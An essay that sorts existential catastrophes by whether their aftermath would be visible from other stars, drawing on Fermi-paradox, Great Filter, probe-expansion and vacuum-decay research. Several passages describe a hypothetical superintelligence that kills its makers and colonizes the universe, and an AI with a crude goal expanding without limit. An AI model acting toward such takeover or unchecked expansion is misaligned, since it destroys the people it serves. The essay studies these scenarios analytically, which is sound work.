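# Loud and silent existential catastrophes: which could be seen from space, and what an empty sky says about them

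## Existential catastrophes, the empty sky and the distinction between loud and silent

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Some would be much easier to see from far away than others. A machine intelligence that killed its makers and built energy collectors around other stars would dim those stars in visible light and brighten them in the infrared, which astronomers in another galaxy might notice. An engineered pandemic with no survivors would leave a planet of empty cities, which instruments like ours could not detect from another star.

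A *loud catastrophe* is an existential catastrophe whose after-effects use or release enough energy to be detectable across interstellar or intergalactic distances. A *silent catastrophe* leaves nothing detectable at such distances. Astronomers have so far confirmed no sign of either kind, or of any civilization that avoided both. How much can be concluded from this depends partly on which kind of catastrophe is being considered.

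### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave an early and influential definition: a risk is existential if the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He called sudden extinctions "bangs". His examples include nuclear war, a doomsday virus, and a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human mind) that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device. The definition also covers disasters that people survive. In a "crunch", humanity continues but never develops much further, and in a "whimper", an advanced civilization arises and then gradually loses whatever was worth having. Bostrom sorted disasters by how they destroy the future, so his categories don't separate those visible from space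 from those that aren't. The virus and the calculating device are both bangs, but only the device would visibly change the solar system. A whimper might also be visible, if the civilization had already rebuilt thousands of stars.

The example of the calculating device also shows that an existential catastrophe need not leave the planet empty. Humanity is gone, but a very capable machine keeps working, perhaps for billions of years. Taken literally, "annihilate" hardly fits this case, since the machine is itself an intelligence that originated on Earth, so the case has to qualify under the clause about lost potential.

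Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares several definitions of the term. She argues against defining it as the extinction of the human species, because the species will go extinct some day whatever happens, and because a descendant species or artificial minds might carry on everything that mattered. Premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life from Earth is a better definition, but it leaves out a nuclear war after which the survivors never rebuild, or a worldwide tyranny that never ends. A wider definition includes any event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Under that definition, helping a stranger across the road is an existential catastrophe if, by some untraceable chain of effects, it leads to permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves thinks that result is odd but tolerable. She also discusses definitions based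 on loss of *expected* value, which depend on what one could have known beforehand, and suggests that "loss of potential", properly understood, means the same thing.

On Greaves's account, a takeover by AI that outlives its makers need not be a catastrophe if the machines are sentient and flourish, or even if they are not sentient but go on to create great numbers of beings with good lives. Whether a catastrophe is loud depends on the physics of its aftermath, so from a distance a loud catastrophe may look exactly like a success. An astronomer who found a galaxy full of engineered stars could measure its output and still not know which had happened.

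### The Fermi question and the Great Filter

The physicist Enrico Fermi once asked over lunch, "Where is everybody?", meaning extraterrestrials. In *Fermi's Paradox*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2009) reduced the puzzle to two premises, that there are no extraterrestrials in the Solar System and that they have had more than enough time to get here. Estimates of how long a civilization would need to settle the Galaxy, in person or by self-copying probes, range from one million to 100 million years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and calculations that Ćirković cited put the median age of Earth-like planets in the Galaxy 1.9 ± 0.7 billion years higher. That difference is about 19 times the longest settlement estimate.

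Ćirković noted that the Fermi puzzle arises whenever we detect no sign of extraterrestrial civilizations, including feats of engineering visible over interstellar distances, even if we have no reason to expect a visit. This version of the Fermi question is the one relevant to catastrophes elsewhere.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, recast it as a claim about probabilities. He listed nine steps from dead matter to the settlement of the universe: a suitable star system, self-reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular bodies, tool-using animals with big brains, the present human stage, and an explosive colonization of space. The last step appears to have happened nowhere that we can see, so at least one of the nine must be very improbable. The *Great Filter* is whatever makes it so rare for dead matter to end in visible *expansion*, meaning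 self-sustaining spread from star to star or galaxy to galaxy.

Hanson argued that competition would make colonists visible. A few groups are enough to start an expansion, even if everyone else stays at home. Groups that use more of the resources they reach will outgrow groups that use less, and a planetary system in its natural state is unlikely to suit them. Collectors made from a star's asteroids could catch a substantial share of its light. More ambitious colonists might take stars apart or enclose them in Dyson spheres, which are shells of collectors that intercept a star's whole output. Hanson counted machine intelligences among the likely colonists, so in his view a machine that had killed its makers and expanded into space would also have passed the filter.

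The filter is *early* if it lies before the human stage and *late* if it lies after. It may also lie in several places at once. In *The Great Filter*, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) give an illustrative calculation with nine hard biological steps and two other conditions (the right star and planet at the start, and a civilization that does not destroy itself). If each of the eleven has a probability of one in a hundred, the chance that a given star system has produced a colonizing civilization by now is 10⁻²², and the observable universe holds roughly 10²² stars. A mostly early filter does not guarantee safety, because self-destruction accounts for only two of the twenty-two powers of ten in this example, yet civilizations at our level destroy themselves 99 times out of 100.

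A late filter does not have to be a catastrophe. Wilman and colleagues also consider civilizations that stabilize their population and energy use and never become conspicuous. They mention critics who deny that there is a paradox because the search for other civilizations has barely begun, and reply that a colonization explosion would have been easy to detect by now. That reply is fair for an expansion that transforms most of the stars it reaches, but weak for anything fainter.

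Astronomers can look for such things only within our *past light cone*, the places and times from which light could have reached us by now. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so we see it as it was 2.5 million years ago. If an expansion began there two million years ago, no telescope on Earth could show it yet. Hanson allowed up to a million years for a civilization to begin expanding, so he claimed only that no such civilization existed within our past light cone as it stood a million years ago.

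### Power and waste heat

Whether an aftermath is visible from afar depends first on its power, the rate at which it uses or releases energy. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. A Sun-like star radiates about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, twenty trillion times as much, and the stars of a large galaxy such as the Milky Way together radiate about 10³⁷ watts. Astronomers often describe these levels with the Kardashev scale, named after the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev. In its usual modern form, a Type I civilization can use about as much energy as its planet receives from its star (about 10¹⁷ watts for the Earth), a Type II civilization can use the output of a star, and a Type III civilization can use that of a galaxy.

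These gaps are wide, but steady growth would close the lower ones quickly. Wilman and colleagues cite a projection in which human energy use grows by 2.6% a year and reaches Type I by 2350. At the same rate it would equal the Sun's output about 1,200 years from now. They reasonably doubt that such growth will continue, since a civilization might well prefer to use energy sparingly. Growth to the scale of a galaxy would be much slower, because even a signal traveling at the speed of light needs on the order of 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way.

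The energy that runs a factory or a computer ends up as heat, and the machinery grows hotter until it radiates heat away as fast as it takes energy in. This unavoidable infrared radiation is called *waste heat*. From equipment near room temperature, it is strongest at a wavelength of about ten micrometres, some twenty times longer than the wavelength at which sunlight peaks. If collectors enclosed a star like the Sun and used all its light, the star would disappear from ordinary photographs, but about 4 × 10²⁶ watts would still leave the system as infrared. Both a thriving civilization and a machine that had replaced one would have to shed this heat.

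### Loud and silent

The two labels come from work on aliens. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, called aliens loud if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they occupy, and quiet if they don't meet all three conditions. Neither word is a standard term for catastrophes, and applying them this way changes their meaning somewhat. A quiet civilization may be alive and content on its home planet, whereas a silent catastrophe has destroyed a civilization or its prospects. A catastrophe can also be loud without any expansion. If Bostrom's calculating device used the Sun's whole output and never left the solar system, it would still radiate as much power as a star, in the infrared.

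The idea is older than the labels "loud" and "silent". Hanson discussed the possibility that a disaster still ahead of us explains the empty sky, and added in parentheses that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Lewis (2015) expanded that remark into a short essay, *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, and referred readers to a more thorough treatment by Katja Grace.

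How loud a catastrophe is depends on how much power its aftermath uses, how long it lasts and how far it spreads, rather than on how destructive it is. One of these can be large while another is small. A full-scale nuclear war would release roughly 10¹⁹ joules, which the Sun radiates in less than a millionth of a second. A permanently stagnant civilization could last as long as the Earth stays habitable without ever using much more power than we do today. Wilman and colleagues discuss "deadly probes", self-copying machines that spread through a galaxy and destroy young civilizations. Stealthy probes could occupy every star system for billions of years while using too little power for anyone to notice.

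The power of an aftermath determines how far away it is visible. Apparent brightness falls with the square of distance, so a source a million times as powerful is visible a thousand times as far away. Duration also matters, because astronomers can see only aftermaths that are still visible when they look. On average, the number visible at once equals the rate at which they begin multiplied by the time each stays visible. If one civilization in the Galaxy suffers an existential catastrophe every million years, and each aftermath stays visible for a thousand years, the chance that one is visible at any given moment is about one in a thousand. If each stays visible for a billion years, about a thousand are visible at once.

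A catastrophe that spreads creates more sources to observe, but its reach does not determine whether it can be seen. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) sorts dangers only by reach: nuclear war and asteroid impacts endanger one planet, supernovae a few star systems, and self-replicating machines or vacuum decay an entire galaxy. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. A supernova is visible across enormous distances, but its light would not show that it had sterilized an inhabited planet nearby.

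Rough values for six catastrophes look like this:

| Catastrophe | Power of the aftermath | How long it lasts | How far it spreads | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansionist superintelligence | A star's output, then that of many stars | Millions to billions of years | From star to star, perhaps between galaxies | Loud |
| Space-capable replicators | Anything from very little to a star's output at each system | As long as they keep copying themselves | From star to star | Loud if they consume what they reach, silent if they stay few or hidden |
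| Planet-bound nanotechnology | At most about the sunlight that falls on one planet | Until the usable material runs out, or longer | One planet | Silent |
| Engineered pandemic | None of its own; human energy use falls towards zero | Months to years | One planet | Silent |
| Nuclear war | A brief burst, then far less than today | Hours for the explosions, years or more for the effects on climate | One planet | Silent |
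| Permanent stagnation | About today's level or lower | Possibly as long as the planet stays habitable | One planet | Silent |

The two rows on self-copying machines differ only in whether the machines can leave their planet. Bostrom imagined robots the size of bacteria that eat or poison the biosphere, and a swarm of them confined to one world would be no easier to find than a plague. Whether the catastrophes in the last four rows are silent also depends on distance and instruments. Scharf, in *It's the End of the World ... Somewhere*, suggested that extraterrestrials in existential trouble might be the easiest to find, and a planet whose air had changed abruptly might be detectable from a nearby star but far too faint to detect from another galaxy.

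If civilizations like ours were common and usually ended in loud catastrophes, we ought to see traces of some of those catastrophes. Silent catastrophes could have ended any number of civilizations without changing what we see. An empty sky is therefore better evidence against frequent loud catastrophes than against frequent silent ones. It is equally good evidence against successful expansions that would look the same from Earth as loud catastrophes.

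## Physical estimates: catastrophes that spread through space

An expansionist superintelligence might eventually use the energy output of many stars, but it would begin on one planet, with the power stations its makers had left running. The most detailed estimates of how machines could grow from such a start come from people who were considering peaceful settlement. Their estimates largely apply here too, because the engineering hardly depends on whether the makers are still alive.

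In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked what humanity would need to send self-copying probes to every galaxy it could ever reach. They asked mainly because, if humanity could do this fairly soon, aliens in millions of other galaxies could have done it long ago and be here by now. They allowed for technology that nobody has built yet, assuming that people can eventually replicate anything that happens in nature, including self-reproduction and intelligence, and that they can automate any task they can perform. If both assumptions hold, the size of the project is no longer an obstacle, because machines can build the machines that do the work.

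### From a planet to a star

The plan needs a great deal of energy. To collect it from the Sun, Armstrong and Sandberg would take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a Dyson sphere made of separate mirrors and collectors in orbit. They begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. At that distance from the Sun, the panels would receive about nine gigawatts and, at the assumed efficiency of one third, deliver about three, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors.

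A tenth of this power is used to launch material off Mercury, which takes about nine million joules per kilogram, and the rest is used for refining or lost. In five years the panels could lift about five million tonnes. If half of that is usable and a square metre of collector weighs about four kilograms, it is enough for nearly 700 square kilometres of new collectors. These beam their power back to Mercury, so the next round of mining goes hundreds of times faster. Allowing five years to process each batch, Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that Mercury would be gone after 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

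Thirty-one years is probably too short a time to dismantle Mercury. They mention that cooling the planet's core could be difficult, and heat looks like a problem throughout the process. By a rough calculation, if even a tenth of the energy that doesn't go into lifting ended up as heat on Mercury during the last four years, the surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's to radiate it away. But even ten thousand years would be short compared with the journeys that follow, and the swarm still gets built as long as each collector can supply the energy to build more than one new collector.

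### From a star to other galaxies

The essential part of each probe is a *replicator*, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself from what it finds there. Existing designs range from a fusion-powered one from 1980, which would weigh 500 tons and take 500 years to copy itself, to a theoretical molecular assembler lighter than a bacterium. Armstrong and Sandberg chose 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak. That comparison is generous, because an acorn already has air, water and soil around it. They also gave results for a 500-ton replicator.

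A fixed launcher, such as an electromagnetic gun or a laser, would give the probe its speed. The probe then needs fuel only for braking, but braking takes a lot of it. To stop 30 grams from 80% of the speed of light, a fusion rocket must set out weighing more than 13 tonnes. A fission rocket that could stop the same load from 99% would outweigh Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore gave the weaker engines lower speeds. For very distant galaxies they also considered probes with no rocket at all, which rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down. Their figures come out as follows:

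| Braking method | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of one probe | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
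| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The six hours in the title are how long the Dyson swarm's entire output would be needed to launch the fusion probes, two to each of 762 million galaxies. With 500-ton replicators, the launch would take 11,400 years, which is still short compared with flights that can last billions of years.

Armstrong and Sandberg considered the dust between galaxies and the efficiency of the rockets the weakest parts of the design. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with about the energy of a grenade. They estimated that about 31 probes would have to set out for one to reach the farthest galaxies, and rounded this up to 40. The number grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to several hundred trillion. They conceded that it would then be hard to get beyond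 the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

If the dust is as thin as assumed, probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies, and probes that left five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light could have reached us from 388 million.

Very little of this would be visible from far away at first. We would be unlikely to notice one Dyson swarm in a distant galaxy, and the probes are tiny and brake only briefly. An expansion becomes conspicuous once the probes' descendants have enclosed a large share of a galaxy's stars, but they don't have to do that. Armstrong and Sandberg thought that "discreetly grabbing the cosmos" would be only slightly harder than doing it openly. Their probes fly straight to their targets and can reach almost everything in one or two jumps, so colonists have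 few generations in which to evolve the wasteful habits Hanson expected. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) makes a related argument about machine industry. The absence of galaxies with conspicuous energy use is evidence that loud galaxy-wide civilizations are rare or absent, but it doesn't rule out machines that spread quietly.

### Superintelligences and runaway replicators

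None of these steps requires a living civilization. A superintelligence that had killed its makers would inherit their factories and rockets, and it would first need only a modest solar plant on Mercury and machines to maintain it. It would also be easy to transport, since Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that the stored data for a replicator's AI and blueprints would weigh no more than a few grams.

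*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2014) explicitly describes this case. In its scenario, a self-improving AI with a primitive goal, such as "maximize performance", is switched on without enough safeguards and finds no reason to stop at the edge of its home world, its solar system or its galaxy. Whether a real superintelligence would want to expand depends on its motives, but the resources required would not deter it. As the physicist Olson pointed out, it would need only one probe that can copy itself and follow detailed instructions to start.

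Replicators without much intelligence are a different matter. In the debates of the 1980s, critics of self-copying probes objected that such machines might reproduce forever and consume everything, against their builders' interests. Olson replied that this is an argument against bad instructions, which sensible designers would avoid. That is a fair defence of deliberate settlement, but it gives no reassurance about accidents, in which a replicator runs away because its instructions are bad.

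A swarm of replicators that could eat the Earth's biosphere would still have trouble leaving the planet. Lifting a kilogram off the Earth takes about 63 million joules, seven times as much as on Mercury, and the swarm would then have to aim at another star, survive the trip and stop there. Replicators that happened to be aboard their makers' spacecraft would avoid the problem of launching. If they then drifted between the stars at about 30 kilometres per second, as many rocks do, they would need about a billion years to cross the Milky Way and a hundred billion to reach a galaxy ten million light-years away. So I expect mindless replicators would stay in one galaxy, if they ever left their planet, whereas a superintelligence could plan to spread through the whole reachable universe.

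### Counting the expansions we could see

Olson modeled expansion on the largest scale the way physicists model a phase change, such as water boiling. Bubbles appear at random places and grow at a steady speed until they fill the whole volume. Each bubble, which Olson called a domain, is a region of space where an expanding civilization, or the machines that replaced it, has taken over the galaxies.

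Two short formulas describe the result. In the form that Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, gave them, they are:

Share of space still unoccupied = exp(−αv³s)

Expected number of visible expanding domains = α(1 − v³)s

The speed of expansion, as a fraction of the speed of light, is v. The appearance rate, α, is the number of expansions that begin per cubic billion light-years per billion years, at the time in cosmic history when they begin most often. It includes both successes and catastrophes, and its value is uncertain by many orders of magnitude. The remaining symbol, s, measures how much opportunity there has been for an expansion to begin somewhere that we could see. It is the volume of our past light cone at each moment, weighted by how often expansions began then compared with the peak, and added up from the Big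 Bang until now. (The volumes are comoving, meaning they are measured on a grid that stretches with the universe.) Olson and Ord used a weighting that follows the formation of Earth-like planets, with a delay of several billion years for evolution. With that weighting and a standard model of the universe, s is about 1,268 Gly³ Gyr, where Gly is a billion light-years and Gyr is a billion years.

Multiplying α by s gives the average number of expansions that have begun within our past light cone. An expansion that moves at speed v covers v times the distance that light covers in the same period, so those that would have had time to get here began in a smaller region, with v³ times the volume of the light cone. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, called this region our "past saturation cone". Any expansion that began inside it would already have taken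 over our galaxy. On average αv³s of them begin there, and if they begin independently of each other, the chance that none did is exp(−αv³s). That chance is the same everywhere, so it is also the share of space that remains free. The expansions that we could see began inside the light cone but outside the saturation cone, and their average number is αs − αv³s, which is the second formula.

Suppose α is 0.001, so that in a cube ten billion light-years on a side one expansion begins every billion years at the peak. Then αs is about 1.27, and the formulas give these values:

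| Speed v | 1 − v³ | Share of space already occupied | Expected number of visible domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.1% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 15% | 1.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.271 | 60% | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.030 | 71% | 0.04 |

If expanders spread at a tenth of the speed of light, they have taken almost none of the universe, and an observer would expect to see about one domain. At 99% of the speed of light, they have taken most of it, and an observer in the remainder would most likely see none. The occupied share and the number of domains depend on α and s, but the factor 1 − v³ does not. It would be the same if civilizations had appeared much earlier or later than Olson and Ord assumed.

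The formulas describe an idealized universe in which all expanders move at the same speed and keep going until they meet others, and the galaxies they take over look different almost at once. "Visible" means visible to a survey that covers the whole sky and misses nothing. For a survey that could detect only a tenth of the domains, the expected number of detections would be a tenth as large.

### Why the fastest expansion is the hardest to see

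If an expansion begins a billion light-years away, its first light takes a billion years to reach us, ignoring the growth of the universe itself. A front moving at a tenth of the speed of light takes ten billion years, so observers here could see it coming for nine billion. That warning time falls to one billion years at half the speed of light, about 110 million at 90%, and ten million at 99%. From the Andromeda galaxy, a front moving at 99% of the speed of light would arrive only about 25,000 years after the first light from the expansion.

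Those intervals are long compared with human history but short compared with the billions of years over which expansions could have begun, so we are unlikely to be living in one. The computer scientist Aaronson explained Hanson's version of this argument to a general audience in *Once we can see them, it's too late*. A telescope could detect a sphere growing at nearly the speed of light only after light from its edge had arrived, and by then the sphere itself would be close behind. Since no sphere has reached us so far, it is no surprise that we aren't in the brief period between the light's arrival and the sphere's.

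In Hanson and colleagues' model, expanders already hold a large part of the universe, so if they moved slowly we should see some of their territory, and it should look big. If they expand faster than roughly three-quarters of the speed of light, an observer in a galaxy they haven't reached is more likely to see none of it than some. Hanson and colleagues concluded that loud aliens, if there are any, expand very fast. They also allowed that a domain's appearance might change too subtly for astronomers to have noticed. In that case expansion could be slower, and a careful search might find the borders of domains as long circular arcs across the sky.

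*On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson 2015) calculates what share of the sky these domains would cover if they expanded at between a tenth and nine-tenths of the speed of light. Olson set the appearance rate by trying several assumptions about whether humanity arrived early or late among civilizations like ours. If we arrived at the average time, domains would on average cover 11% of the sky at a tenth of the speed of light, 0.7% at half and 0.016% at nine-tenths. If we are unusually late (by two standard deviations), there must be more expanders, and the shares rise to 98%, 21% and 0.5%. In a third set of scenarios, which uses the appearance rate that best fits our date of arrival, the nearest domain expanding at half the speed of light would typically cover 0.22% of the sky. That is more than 400 times the area of the full moon, although the galaxies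 in it would be on the order of a billion light-years away.

*Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (Olson 2015) examined 81 scenarios. In every scenario where expanders travelled at 0.9 times the speed of light, the average number visible was below one, however far telescopes could see. Olson noted that technology good enough for very fast travel is probably also good enough to re-engineer galaxies thoroughly, so the expanders whose galaxies would stand out most are the ones we are least likely to see. An unaligned superintelligence near the limits of technology would presumably be one of these. Runaway replicators that drifted from star to star would be among the slowest expanders, and if they used enough energy to be visible, their neighbours could watch them for a very long time.

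A delay between the probes' arrival and visible change shortens the warning further. Olson distinguished the front of probes, which nobody could see, from the front of finished engineering that follows it. If machines need ten million years to transform a galaxy (the value he used in the 81 scenarios), the first visible change in our example comes ten million years after the start. For probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light from a billion light-years away, that delay uses up nearly all the warning, so the first probes would get here at about the same time as the first sign of them. With faster probes and a longer delay, the expansion of the universe can make the visible front advance faster than light. No signal travels faster than light, because the probes brought the instructions earlier, but watching the expansion from a distance becomes practically impossible.

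### Vacuum decay

Vacuum decay is the hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) explains that it could happen if our vacuum doesn't already have the lowest possible energy, either spontaneously or because a large enough disturbance sets it off. According to *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007), a bubble with quite different laws of physics would form, grow at the speed of light, the fastest possible speed, and destroy whatever it engulfed.

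Vacuum decay belongs among existential catastrophes of a civilization's own making because a civilization might cause it by accident. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to research on the far future of the universe, lists a small literature on whether intelligent communities could trigger the decay with very high-energy experiments. Such an accident would destroy more than any other catastrophe considered so far, and no survivor anywhere would have seen it, because light from the edge of the bubble travels no faster than the edge. In Olson's second formula, setting v = 1, which means expansion at the speed of light, makes the expected number of visible domains zero, however many there are.

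A catastrophe that spread more slowly than light would be visible from Earth before it arrived. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, considered chain reactions of this kind that destroy matter. If such reactions were common, astronomers would see round dark regions created by those that had not yet reached us. At a tenth of the speed of light, a region that began to form a billion light-years away would be visible for nine billion years before it reached us.

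Tegmark and Bostrom wanted to know how often natural disasters of this kind destroy planets. The question came up because of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States. A safety report had argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and that the world is still here. But observers always find that their own planet has survived, even if most planets have not. Tegmark and Bostrom noted that our existence alone doesn't seem to rule out a universe in which vacuum decay sterilizes a typical neighbourhood every 10,000 years and we have been extraordinarily lucky. According to *Probing the Improbable*, the collider had been running for five years before they noticed and closed this gap in the safety argument.

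Their solution was to look for evidence that doesn't depend on our own survival. The other planets of the solar system have not turned into black holes or lumps of strange matter (a hypothetical form of matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact), and many stars are more than ten billion years old. If these objects had been destroyed, we would probably still be here to notice. This evidence doesn't help with vacuum decay, which would spread at the speed of light and so would have destroyed us too.

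Tegmark and Bostrom used the age of the Earth to limit how often vacuum decay could occur. If bubbles swept through space frequently, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a bubble came through. With one sterilization per billion years on average, a region of space is about 20 times less likely to last nine billion years than six. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late if bubbles are frequent. Tegmark and Bostrom took an estimate of when habitable planets form, multiplied it by the chance that the region had survived until then, and calculated how probable it was that a planet with observers would be as young as ours. They ruled out an average interval shorter than 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence and one shorter than 1.1 billion years at 99.9%, which limits such catastrophes to roughly one per billion years.

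Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objected that the date of the Earth's formation generally can't be used to limit the rate of catastrophes. If catastrophes destroy planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first five billion years is the same whenever it formed. The argument works only if a catastrophe can also prevent planets from forming later in the same place. An asteroid can't hit a planet that doesn't exist yet, and a black hole that passes through before a solar system forms is unlikely to still be there afterward. The objection seems right to me for most of the dangers on Tegmark and Bostrom's list. It is much weaker for vacuum decay, since a region that has decayed will never form an Earth. In their extended paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the Earth's age only to limit the rate of vacuum decay.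 They use the survival of planets and stars to limit the rate of the other exotic disasters.

The bound may even be too cautious. A bubble that reaches a given point could have started anywhere from which light has had time to arrive, and in a young universe that region grows very quickly. Tegmark and Bostrom credit the astronomer Jordi Miralda-Escudé with pointing out that the chance of escaping decay should therefore fall more sharply with time than they had assumed, which makes Earth's late formation stronger evidence for a low decay rate. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* notes that no finite period of observation can prove that the rate is zero, though a long enough one would be strong statistical evidence against rapid decay.

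To apply the bound to accelerators, Tegmark and Bostrom relied on the Brookhaven report's estimate that nature produces dangerous collisions at least a thousand times more often than accelerators do. This gave a risk of at most one in a trillion per year. Kent replied that on sufficiently conservative assumptions the report supports a factor of only ten, which would raise the limit to one in ten billion per year. He also disputed that one in a trillion is "reassuringly small" when the loss would include all future generations.

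None of this limits how often civilizations destroy themselves. Tegmark and Bostrom said that their bound does not cover nuclear war, engineered microorganisms or nanotechnology. They did include "a hostile space-colonizing robot race" from elsewhere, but it fits their calculation badly because they assumed a constant rate since the Big Bang, and no such robots could have existed until somebody had evolved to build them. Kent also remarked that robots would be more likely to colonize existing planets than to wait for new ones to form. Tegmark and Bostrom's figure therefore can't be used to estimate Olson's α.

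Loud catastrophes are therefore not always observed, and if they were more frequent, they might not be any more likely to be seen. Suppose expansions begin just often enough that an observer in free space would see one domain on average. According to Olson's formulas, 87% of the universe is then still free if domains expand at half the speed of light, and 7% if they expand at 90% of the speed of light. At 99%, less than one part in a hundred trillion is free, so almost every place from which someone could have seen an expansion coming would already be inside a domain.

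## Physical estimates: catastrophes that stay on one planet

Even if machines used all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, that would be only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so the Sun's glare would hide them. To detect a catastrophe that stays on one planet, astronomers would have to look for subtler changes in the planet's air, on its surface or in orbit around it.

Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley-James (2015), in *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations*, tried to work out what those changes might be. Using Earth as their example, they considered only self-inflicted disasters that destroy a civilization completely. For each one, they asked what a distant observer could see and for how long. Some of their arithmetic needs correcting, and most of the corrections make the traces fainter or shorter-lived.

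### Nuclear war

Stevens and colleagues estimate the yield of the world's nuclear arsenals at about 6 million kilotonnes of TNT. A kilotonne is about 4.2 × 10¹² joules, so that is about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ joules. They give the figure as 2.5 × 10¹⁶ joules in one place and about 10¹⁹ in another, but only the larger value is close to the calculated total.

The first sign of a nuclear war would be a flash of gamma rays. Astronomers already watch the sky for gamma-ray bursts, which are stellar explosions that release around 10⁴⁴ joules. Stevens and colleagues compared the arsenal with a burst that went off about 130 million light-years away in 1998. If that burst released 10⁴⁴ joules, it had 4 × 10²⁴ times the energy of the arsenal. Brightness falls with the square of distance, so the arsenal would look as bright from two trillion times closer. That is about four times the distance from the Earth to the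 Sun, or not quite as far as Jupiter is from the Sun. (They rounded the factor to one trillion and got eight times.)

For the flash to look that bright from the nearest star, the arsenal would have to be about four billion times larger. Gamma-ray telescopes can detect much fainter bursts than this one, but even one that could pick up a flash a million times fainter would detect a nuclear war from only a thousand times farther away, less than 2% of the way to the nearest star. The estimate also assumes that all the weapons explode together, but in a real war they would go off over hours or days.

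Fallout lasts longer than the flash, and its radiation would ionize the air and strengthen the airglow, the faint light the upper atmosphere gives off at night. Stevens and colleagues expected the airglow's brightest visible feature, a green oxygen line at 558 nanometres, to become about ten times brighter and stay bright for several years. They thought instruments only modestly more sensitive than those of the time might detect it.

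That looks much too hopeful. At the brightness Stevens and colleagues give (1,400 rayleighs; the rayleigh is the usual unit for airglow), the whole planet would emit about 2.5 gigawatts of green light, while the Earth reflects about 20 million times as much sunlight. A spectrograph that isolates the green line would make the glow easier to detect, but they too expected reflected light to dominate.

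They probably also overestimated the fallout. They spread the arsenal evenly over the land and arrived at one 25-kilotonne bomb per square kilometre, but the correct figure is one per 600 square kilometres. Near the Soviet test site they used for comparison, radiation fell to background levels after about 100 days, so a glow that lasts for years seems unlikely.

Nuclear explosions also produce nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone when they reach the stratosphere. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so its loss would alter the planet's spectrum. Dust and soot would make the air several times more opaque for several years and severely affect the climate for at least ten. The dust would also be a sign of war, but it would hide the other signs and could come from an asteroid impact instead. Stevens and colleagues concluded that one sign alone would prove little. Astronomers would need to have measured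 the planet's air before the war and then to detect several changes in quick succession.

### Engineered pandemics

A pandemic releases no energy, so Stevens and colleagues considered the gases that decaying bodies would add to the air. They imagined an engineered virus that spreads almost instantly and kills everyone, although they noted that ordinary epidemics die down as hosts become scarce. Bacteria that decompose bodies without oxygen give off methanethiol, a sulphur gas that only living things are known to produce.

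The quantity of methanethiol depends on how much sulphur bodies contain. Stevens and colleagues assumed that sulphur makes up at most 1% of dry body mass, that a tenth of it is in the amino acid methionine, and that bacteria turn all of that into methanethiol. These assumptions give about 800 million kilograms when applied to their figure for human biomass, but they printed 100 million. Their biomass figure is also doubtful. They took 280 billion kilograms to be the carbon in human bodies, but that is roughly the total weight of the bodies, including water. Correcting for this brings the result back down to between 100 and 200 million kilograms.

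Sunlight would break the methanethiol down quickly. One of the products, ethane, is easier to detect, but it lasts less than a year in air like the Earth's. The atmospheric model therefore implies that an astronomer would have to observe the planet within a year of the deaths.

If the virus killed all animals, about 60 trillion kilograms of dead matter would release about 90 billion kilograms of methanethiol over about 30 years. Ethane would then absorb more infrared light between 11 and 13 micrometres, and the change might remain detectable for years. This more visible case would require a virus that could infect everything from insects to whales.

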